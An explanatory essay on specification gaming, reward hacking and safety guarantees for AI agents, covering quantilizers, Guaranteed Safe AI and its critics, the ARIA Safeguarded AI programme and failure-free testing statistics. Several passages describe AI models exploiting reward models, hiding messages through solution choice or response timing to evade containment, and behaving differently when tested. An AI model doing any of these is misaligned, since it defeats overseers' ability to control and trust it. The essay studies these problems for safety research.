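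Developers often learn the score from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand, but a learned score can have gaps too. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. Each had to choose between a good answer and one designed to exploit the scoring. The models' average rates of choosing the good answer ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, where guessing would give 50%. On an attack called hedge stripping, one model chose the good answer in only 21.4% of pairs, which suggests that it rewarded answers for sounding certain. An agent trained on that score could learn not to express uncertainty.

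### Treating the score as evidence

One remedy is for the agent to treat its score as a clue to what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Formally, the probability that a designer with true reward R chooses a proxy is proportional to

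exp(β × V),

where V is the true reward that an agent following the proxy would earn in the training environment, and β expresses how good the designer is at choosing. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the proxy to the rewards that the designer may have meant.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains no lava, so she forgets to mention it in the proxy, the reward function she writes for the robot. Her opinion of lava has no effect on how well any proxy works on that map, so her choice of proxy gives the robot no information about lava, and it stays as uncertain as before. When the robot later encounters lava, it plans for the worst reward it considers plausible and goes around. A robot that takes the proxy literally may drive straight through.

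The method would also help with the 100 hours. Suppose the developers chose the score √s for projects where the agent could spend at most 50 hours on speed. On those projects, √s and √s + √a both lead the agent to spend 50 hours on speed. An agent that knew this would realise that the developers might care about accuracy and would be careful on a project without the limit.

The robot reliably avoided lava in the simplest simulations. It did less well when the proxy depended on a classifier that was trained only on dirt, grass and targets and could mistake lava for a target.

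A serious objection is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They reply that the robot could use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. But questions help only if the robot considers the true reward, or something close to it, as a possibility. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still needs a starting set of possible rewards that a computer can reason about. The method also assumes that the designer's errors follow a simple pattern. If she systematically overlooks a kind of harm that occurs in training, the robot may conclude that she doesn't mind it.

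### Acting well under every specification in a set

Designers can also list several possible specifications and ask the agent to do reasonably well under all of them. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible result under a specification and the result the agent gets. The agent chooses the policy whose largest regret across the specifications is smallest.

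Suppose the agent with 100 hours doesn't know whether the true utility is √s or √s + √a. The best possible results are 10 and 14.14, so the two regrets are

10 − √s and 14.14 − √s − √a.

As s grows beyond 50 hours, the first falls and the second rises. Both equal 0.9 at about 83 hours on speed. If accuracy does matter, true utility is then 13.2, much better than the 10 from ignoring it.

If the agent maximised its worst-case utility instead of minimising regret, it would spend all 100 hours on speed. The utility function that omits accuracy never gives the higher value of the two, so it is always the worst case. Adding a rule that sounds cautious can therefore leave the original problem in place.

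Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid having to list the specifications. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy when the agent follows a reference policy, such as its current behaviour. If the true reward is one of these, then the new policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least

rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²).

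G is the gain in proxy reward, and D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference policy. The formula expresses rewards in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a gain of 1 and a departure of 1.5 guarantee an improvement of about 0.38. If the gain doubles to 2 but the departure grows to 20, the guarantee drops to −0.8. The new policy might then be worse than the reference policy, so the agent should accept the smaller gain.

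In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that also penalises departures from the reference policy.

But the guarantee fails if the true reward lies outside the set. Designers can make the set larger by assuming a lower r, but this makes the agent more cautious. They can't measure r exactly without knowing the true reward, though they could estimate it by having people judge a sample of ordinary behaviour. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything that the reference policy never does, because a correlation measured on old behaviour doesn't limit how bad new behaviour could be.

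Human feedback can also change the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy repaired this way is no longer hackable in the less strict sense.

### Limiting optimisation with a quantilizer

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer works without a list of what the designer might have meant. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of acting. For the refund agent, the base distribution could describe how experienced staff respond to complaints. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the agent's utility function and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the staff, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

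Let p(x) be the probability of action x in the base distribution, and let c(x) be the harm that the utility function leaves out, which is never negative. Because the top actions have a total probability of q, the quantilizer picks each of them with probability p(x)/q and never picks any other. (Ties at the cut-off don't change the result.) Its expected harm is therefore

Σ_top (p(x)/q) × c(x) = (1/q) × Σ_top p(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ_all p(x)c(x).

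The last sum is the expected harm from the staff, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If the staff cause an average of £2 of unmeasured harm per complaint, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% of actions causes at most £20 on average, and one that uses the top 1% causes at most £200. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. A maximiser has no such limit, because it could choose an action that does enormous damage but that the staff take only once in a million cases.

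A quantilizer needs a good base distribution. Suppose people usually spend between 20 and 60 hours on speed, with every amount in that range equally likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then spends between 56 and 60 hours and gets an average true utility of 14.1. But if the base distribution is uniform from 0 to 100 hours, the quantilizer spends between 90 and 100. Its average true utility is then 11.9, which is worse than the 13.3 from choosing at random from that whole range.

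*Quantilizers and Generative Models* sets out the main objection, that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful. Finding an action in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples from the base distribution, and the limit on harm becomes 1,000 times looser. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that optimise without a base distribution, in cases where that distribution is safe and a little selection is enough. Handling complaints might be such a case, since staff already do it well, but curing cancer is not, because no ordinary action would succeed.

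Long tasks weaken the guarantee much more. If an agent makes 20 decisions in a conversation and quantilizes each one with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can be up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. The limit stays at 10 times if the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each decision, but some harm comes from combinations of decisions, like two £150 refunds on one order. Quantilizing whole conversations restores the original limit, though the agent then has to compare complete plans.

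The guarantee also assumes that the utility function leaves out only harm. *When to use quantilization* points out that if the function can omit unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harm, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. For example, if staff make some costly mistakes but also do customers many kindnesses that the score ignores, a quantilizer could repeat the mistakes without the kindnesses.

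Developers of language models already use a looser limit by penalizing a model for moving too far from a base model on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this works well if large errors in the reward are extremely rare. If they are more common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. It can behave normally almost all the time and occasionally produce an output whose reward is far too high, which barely changes its average distance from the base model. A quantilizer prevents this by limiting how much more likely each action can become. Large errors appeared to be extremely rare in the reward models tested, but the paper warns that they are more common in many real-world applications.

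## Can a guarantee survive an inaccurate model of the environment?

Developers who aren't sure which utility function is right can ask an agent to do reasonably well under several. Similarly, they can prove a property for every environment in a large set instead of just one.

The refund agent's £200 cap failed when software sent the same payment request twice. The shop could rewrite the environment model so that each request may take effect once or twice. Under this model, a £200 cap on requests could let a customer receive £400, but a £100 cap would keep the total to £200. Because the model makes no claim about how often duplicates happen, the new proof holds whether they are common or never occur. However, the agent would have to consult a manager about every refund above £100, and the proof would still fail if the network ever delivered a request three times.

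### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety guarantees for powerful AI on models of this kind. Its 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro.

The design consists of an environment model, a safety specification and a verifier. As in Omohundro's earlier design, the AI system can carry out an action or plan only after the verifier approves it.

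The verification question S, E ⊨ P has a yes-or-no answer. Guaranteed Safe AI allows the answer to be a number:

- the environment model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next;
- the specification gives each combination of policy and environment model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of causing no serious harm;
- the verifier calculates or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the value falls in a permitted range.

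Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help choose the permitted range because it reflects how much risk people accept. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins, which is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues ask of AI developers.

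Each part can be more or less rigorous, so the paper ranks the options for each by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows the lowest and highest levels for each part and one in between.

| Part | Weakest level | An intermediate level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | 0: none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
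| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for failures that uses only inputs and outputs | 10: a sound bound on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

On these scales, the refund agent's £200 cap is a level 3 specification. The proof that its record of unapproved refunds never exceeds £200 comes close to level 5 for the environment, because it assumes nothing about customers or the language model. Level 4 would require a proof that the environment model follows from the laws of physics, which Dalrymple and colleagues admit would take immense computation.

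They consider the verifier strong only at levels 8 to 10. At levels 6 and 7, it would cover every case if it ran forever, but at any given moment it may have missed something important. Level 8 adds a formula for how much it hasn't covered yet.

A system can sensibly combine several levels, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of its users. But if the safety property depends on what users do, a better sensor model won't make up for a bad user model.

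### Accurate but not exact

An environment model doesn't have to be exact. Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 paper, gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). If that bound holds, a proof can rely on it even though the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. Such a model is an over-approximation, so it may be loose but must not exclude anything that can happen.

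The model can assign probabilities to uncertain events, for example that a valve sticks 1% of the time. It can also list possibilities without probabilities, for example that an operator may press any of four buttons, and the proof then has to hold for all four. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend listing possibilities for human behaviour, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

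A probability interval combines the two. Suppose an agent controls a pump, and the specification allows at most an 8% risk that the pump fails during a 24-hour period. The engineers don't know the exact failure rate, but they are confident that in every hour the probability of failure is between 0.001 and 0.003, whatever happened earlier. The pump therefore gets through each hour with a probability of at least 0.997, and the risk over 24 hours is at most

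1 − 0.997²⁴ ≈ 7.0%.

This meets the specification. The proof doesn't need the true rate, and the rate may even vary from hour to hour within the interval.

Now suppose a seal has worn out and the true rate is 0.005. The risk is then

1 − 0.995²⁴ ≈ 11.3%.

The calculation that gave 7.0% contains no mistake, but the guarantee is void because the model excluded something that could happen.

A wider interval would have prevented this. If the engineers had allowed rates up to 0.006, the bound would have been 13.4%, which holds even with the worn seal. But that is above the 8% limit, so the verifier would have rejected the agent even on days when the seal was fine. An interval from 0 to 1 always contains the actual rate but gives no useful guarantee. The engineers need an interval that contains the actual rate and is still narrow enough to be useful, and the proof doesn't show whether they have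 found one.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, an agent proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day, 84.5% for a week and about 0.02% for a year. The formula is correct, but no proof gives the value of ε. Engineers who didn't think of worn seals would probably also have underestimated the chance that they had overlooked something.

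### Monitoring and re-verification

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the running system for observations that don't fit the model, since any model may be wrong. If such observations appear, a trusted backup takes over, as in the Simplex design. A backup is needed because switching the agent off may not be safe, for example when it is driving a car.

Monitoring works best for sudden, visible departures from the model. If the water pressure in the model never exceeds 5 bar, a single reading of 7 bar is enough to trigger an alarm, but a wrong probability in the model is much harder to detect.

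Suppose the pump has ten near misses for every failure. The model then allows near misses in at most 3% of hours, while the true figure with the worn seal is 5%. Over one day, the average is at most 0.7 near misses according to the model and 1.2 in reality, a difference too small for the engineers to detect. After 30 days the figures are about 22 and 36, which is a fairly clear difference, but by then the pump has a 97% chance of having failed. A company with 100 equally worn pumps could gather the same amount of data in less than eight hours.

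Engineers can also approve the agent for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or move to a safe state. Suppose they inspect the seal before each approval. If the seal wears out just after an inspection, the pump runs at the higher failure rate until the next one. The risk of a failure in that time is 11.3% with daily inspections and 3.0% with inspections every six hours.

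The benefit comes from the inspections. If the engineers repeated the proof every six hours using the old interval, they would approve the worn pump four times a day, and the daily risk would still be 11.3%.

Ammann notes that shorter periods make each proof easier but leave less time to produce the next one. In one version of the Simplex design, the proof only has to cover the next couple of steps and show that the backup can still recover afterwards. She therefore thinks guarantees over short periods would still be useful. That seems right for a pump with a reliable backup, but it is less convincing for an agent whose mistakes take months to appear, such as one that plans medical research.

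### Do the proofs say anything about the real world?

In the subtitle of *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro call proof "the only path to controllable AGI". Dalrymple and colleagues make a weaker claim, that guarantees should be one part of a varied research effort. They mention that guarantees might also come from extracting a readable program from the AI system and proving that program safe.

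The most detailed criticism comes from an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a popular software testing tool. Ammann's post answers both, and Omohundro also replied in the comments.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas AI agents act in the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but they had not proved that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software.

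Ammann accepts that guarantees are about models but replies that a sound over-approximation lets them carry over to the world. Her reasoning is valid: if the pump's actual failure rate is below 0.003, its actual daily risk is at most 7.0%. Dickson also says that supporters promise failure rates of zero. That fairly describes some of Tegmark and Omohundro's claims, but the 2024 definition explicitly allows bounds like this one.

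It is harder to show that anyone can build such models for complicated physical systems. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But she acknowledges that the simulation had no certified limit on its error, so it was useful but not sound.

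Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an important advantage because other people can then challenge them. However, a proof accounts for the worn seal only if someone put it in the model, whereas a trial on a real pump includes it even if nobody thought of it.

### Threats that are hard to model

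According to Dickson, the most serious threats are also the hardest to model. His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it can't produce anything dangerous. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a whole human body for years to predict exactly what a new virus would do to someone. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

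Omohundro replies that a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. He says he and Tegmark never proposed to calculate which sequences are safe. This answer succeeds because the proof is about a machine and a list, and the list is much like a software agent's list of approved tools. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers would have to wait for its approval before making anything new.

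But the more ambitious idea appears in the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, so the critics did not invent it. The paper describes a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set limit. Omohundro's list doesn't show that such verification is possible.

Ammann argues that to show a virus can't infect people, scientists would only need to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. The test would be an over-approximation, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

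This is much easier than simulating a body, but it is sound only if the list of ways into a cell is complete. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the surface of cells, so a model that considered only the proteins themselves could miss them. The test also doesn't cover other harms, such as a gene for a poison or a disease of food crops. Ammann says her plan is too hard for current technology.

She agrees with Dickson about some threats. She considers Guaranteed Safe AI suitable for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Its scope therefore excludes the refund agent's conversations but not the agent's payments.

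This is a problem for the more ambitious aims. Ammann wants to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate the people who use them, and one commenter asked how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Her post suggests limiting how much the AI can communicate. If a problem has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the AI can hide a 10-bit message in its choice of solution, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a proof shows that only one solution exists, the AI can only give that solution or refuse, so it can communicate only one bit.

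The idea is clever because it replaces a model of the human mind with a limit on information. But it works only for problems with one or a small number of solutions, and few business plans or research projects fit that description. The commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify. Another pointed out that the AI could also send information through the time it takes to answer, so the proof would have to cover timing too.

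### Unknown starting conditions

Dickson also argues that even a perfect model would be useless without detailed measurements of the world at the start. He cites a project by Google scientists that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann replies that complete measurements are necessary only for exact predictions. This is her best answer, and verification tools already work without complete measurements. In the braking example from the competition for neural network verification, the proof covered a range of starting positions, so nobody would have to measure the car's position exactly.

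The method works as long as the range of possible states stays small. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow quickly until nearly any state is possible. An opponent who deliberately chooses the worst possibility causes a similar problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the problem of chaos by arguing that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, then the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. This argument shows at most that a good model could exist. People might be unable to read the AI's own model, and that model needs to be accurate only about what happens if the AI follows its plan. A safety proof, however, has to cover every outcome that the specification depends on, including what happens when the plan goes wrong.

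### Has the difficulty only been moved?

Hatfield-Dodds first argues that large neural networks are far too big for formal verification. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but the objection doesn't apply to their design, which verifies a network's proposals rather than the network itself.

His second argument is that with Guaranteed Safe AI "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because developers still have to show that the environment model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

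Shifting the problem from understanding an agent to modeling its environment can be worthwhile if the environment is simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so an agent's environment may be easier to understand than the agent. Similarly, in the work on Signal, the text that people had to trust was far shorter than the proof. A company can also reuse an environment model when it replaces its AI system. But if the environment consists largely of people, the model may be harder to get right than the agent, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies.

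He also doubts that developers can avoid the problem by building AI only as a tool that answers questions, because someone could ask the tool what to do next and connect its answers to a robot, creating an agent. Omohundro proposes tools that accept only formal problems and return solutions with proofs. But he warns that even models small enough for a phone may soon be capable of harm. He wants proofs to protect the infrastructure that such models might attack, a goal that doesn't depend on everyone choosing the safe design.

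A commenter on Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, also complained that supporters cite simple, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that narrow applications would still matter a great deal if they protected power grids, water supplies and computer networks. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't show that the approach can contain a highly capable general-purpose agent.

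The commenter also objects that run-time monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", which suggests certainty, but it is less fair to the method, because a proof with stated assumptions gives engineers a list of things to monitor. For the pump, that list would start with the failure rate.

Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie the proof to a particular system. This is fairly easy for software, since a buyer can check that a program is identical to the verified one, but a physical machine may have manufacturing defects that no such check can detect.

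Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with models and specifications, at least until it became superhuman, when the help would come too late. Ammann expected AI assistants for modelling fairly soon. By late 2026, AI agents had written very large proofs about software and, in several projects, had also drafted the specifications. Ammann was therefore right about the pace, but Dickson was right about where the hard part would be, since people still have to check those specifications. These successes were also in software, where the environment is mostly a processor or an operating system that people designed and documented.

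### The Safeguarded AI programme

The same commenter called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another replied that the paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, should serve as tests.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024, with David Dalrymple as its director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

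Under the plan, some teams would develop tools for writing models and checking proofs, others would train AI systems to use those tools, and the rest would apply the results. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on the applications. SAILS, a team working on the programme's physical applications, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

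In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do the formal work without special training, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million for this part to the tools and broadened their purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

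ARIA later dropped a planned call for more projects on physical systems and gave priority to cybersecurity, but existing projects could run to their planned end. The original applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat interface. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If companies release such systems anyway, demonstrating a safer way is less likely to change how people use them.

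By the time the new thesis appeared in May 2026, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser. According to the thesis, ARIA would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with secure software, because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple had also said that results come faster in information technology, which matters if AI is about to change society sooner than expected. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in millions of Android devices.

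In August 2026, ARIA moved the programme from its Mathematics for Safe AI research area to another, Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA's only stated reason, in a note on Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), is "an evolution of our research portfolio". ARIA also says there that the original beliefs still hold and that no active funding was affected, so the reorganisation is not evidence against the proposal.

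The earlier changes are more informative. ARIA's reasons for them don't include a failed guarantee or an environment that a team found impossible to model. One reason supports Ammann's prediction that AI would soon make formal work much cheaper. But the hope that governments and companies would agree to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has suffered a serious setback, and a proof can't protect anyone from a system whose owner never submits it to a verifier.

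Dalrymple's views have changed too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he explained why he had turned to an approach based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. These changes may indicate how urgently he thinks the world needs guarantees, but they aren't evidence about whether anyone can build a sound model of a power grid.

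The shift to cybersecurity leaves that question largely open. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page includes a funding call for proofs of security "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". These are still environment models, but they describe computers and attackers instead of pumps and patients. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams still aim to soundly over-approximate a wide range of applications, and the new thesis keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later goals. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so these fields may get little testing before then.

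## How much confidence can failure-free testing give?

The safety proof for the pump relied on the probability of failure being at most 0.003 per hour. No proof can establish that bound, but engineers could get it from testing. If they run the pump for 1,000 hours without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than 0.003 per hour.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

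(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the refund agent gets through 5,000 test conversations without a violation, the shop can claim a violation rate of at most 6 in 10,000. At a million conversations a year, that rate still allows up to 600 violations a year. To claim a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 test conversations without a violation.

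The American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one machine.

The 95% confidence level describes the method, not the probability that the claim is true. If the real failure rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a team would then need about 47,000 conversations instead of 30,000 to support the same claim.

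### What the rule assumes

The trials must be independent. Suppose the 5,000 conversations are 50 complaints, each reworded 100 times, and the agent treats every version of a complaint alike. The team has then in effect run only 50 trials, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.06%.

The bound also applies only while the system stays the same. A thousand failure-free hours with a new seal give no bound for a pump with a worn one. A new model, instruction or tool can change the refund agent just as much. A repair can too, so if the team fixes a fault it found in testing, it has to restart the count of failure-free tests from zero.

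The sample must come from the operational profile, the mix of situations in real use. Suppose 1% of real customers falsely claim a bereavement and the tests include no such claims. The agent could pay all of these customers and still have a perfect test record. Sampling from last year's complaints would help until customers changed their methods. An agent that can tell it is being tested may also behave differently in real use.

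Finally, the bound assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never checks for a certain kind of failure, such as a written promise of £900, no number of clean conversations can bound how often that failure occurs.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

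They also examined two proposed shortcuts. One is to repair bugs as they appear and extrapolate the decline in failure probability. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

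The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But separate teams often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicts. Measuring how often very reliable versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of one ultra-reliable program, so this shortcut saves no testing.

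Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose we know nothing about a system except that it has run for t hours without failing, and we considered every failure rate equally plausible at the start. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

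This probability is one half when s = t. A system that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failure, and it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of completing a billion more.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

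Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, their target needs only 16 days of testing. The exception was of little use to them because a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, but it matters for software agents. The shop can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. At $0.80 each, roughly what an airline task cost with Soteria's checks, 30,000 conversations cost $24,000. Establishing a bound of one in a million would cost $2.4 million, and that bound would apply only to simulated customers.

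### What driverless cars have recorded

Testing of self-driving cars is the best-documented attempt to show low failure rates by experience. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND researchers used a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

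Ten years later, Waymo, which runs one of the largest fleets of driverless taxis, has covered almost exactly that distance. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) gave a total of just over 220 million up to March, so roughly 50 million came in the next three months.

These miles include at least one fatal crash. According to the website Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour in San Francisco in January 2025 hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts here because the human benchmark also includes deaths in which a driver was blameless. Even if this was the only death, the 95% upper bound is 4.7 deaths per 271.3 million miles, or about 1.7 per 100 million. That is above the human benchmark of 1.09, so the record doesn't yet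 show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers.

The evidence about serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets. That is about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Over 271.3 million miles, this puts an upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles on Waymo's rate of such crashes, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

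Serious crashes are about 20 times as common as the deaths in RAND's benchmark, so testing for them takes fewer miles. About 14 million miles without a serious crash would have been enough to show a rate below that of human drivers. Developers of other agents can also measure a milder, more common failure, as long as they have reason to think that the rare, severe one becomes less likely as the milder one does.

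Small samples remain a problem even in this large record. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles around Atlanta, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as they are would have a 15% chance of having none. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, covered about 50 million miles. It found a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

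The assumptions behind the rule of three also limit the result. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also assesses each new software release, so the total combines the records of several versions of the system.

The result also depends on how failure is defined. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counted 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, using a much broader definition of "serious". In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Leaving out such crashes would make the cars look better, but it would require judging fault in every human crash too.

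Kalra and Paddock's argument was about evidence before release, so Waymo's record doesn't refute it. Waymo built most of that record by carrying passengers, which exposed the public to the risk while the company was still measuring it.

### Adding what people knew beforehand

The rule of three uses only the test record, but nobody releases a car without earlier evidence from design reviews, simulations and similar systems. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that the realistic question is how much the test driving adds to the claims people could already make.

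Bayesian methods answer this by combining a prior, which expresses beliefs before the test, with the test results. In a simple version, the earlier evidence counts as b imaginary trials without a failure. After n real trials without a failure, the 95% bound is about

3 / (b + n).

If the shop's earlier evidence counts as 20,000 clean conversations, then 10,000 more are enough for a bound of 1 in 10,000. This bound is easier to interpret, because given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below it. The weakness is that the 20,000 conversations are imaginary, so an optimistic team can choose a large b and reach the bound with almost no testing.

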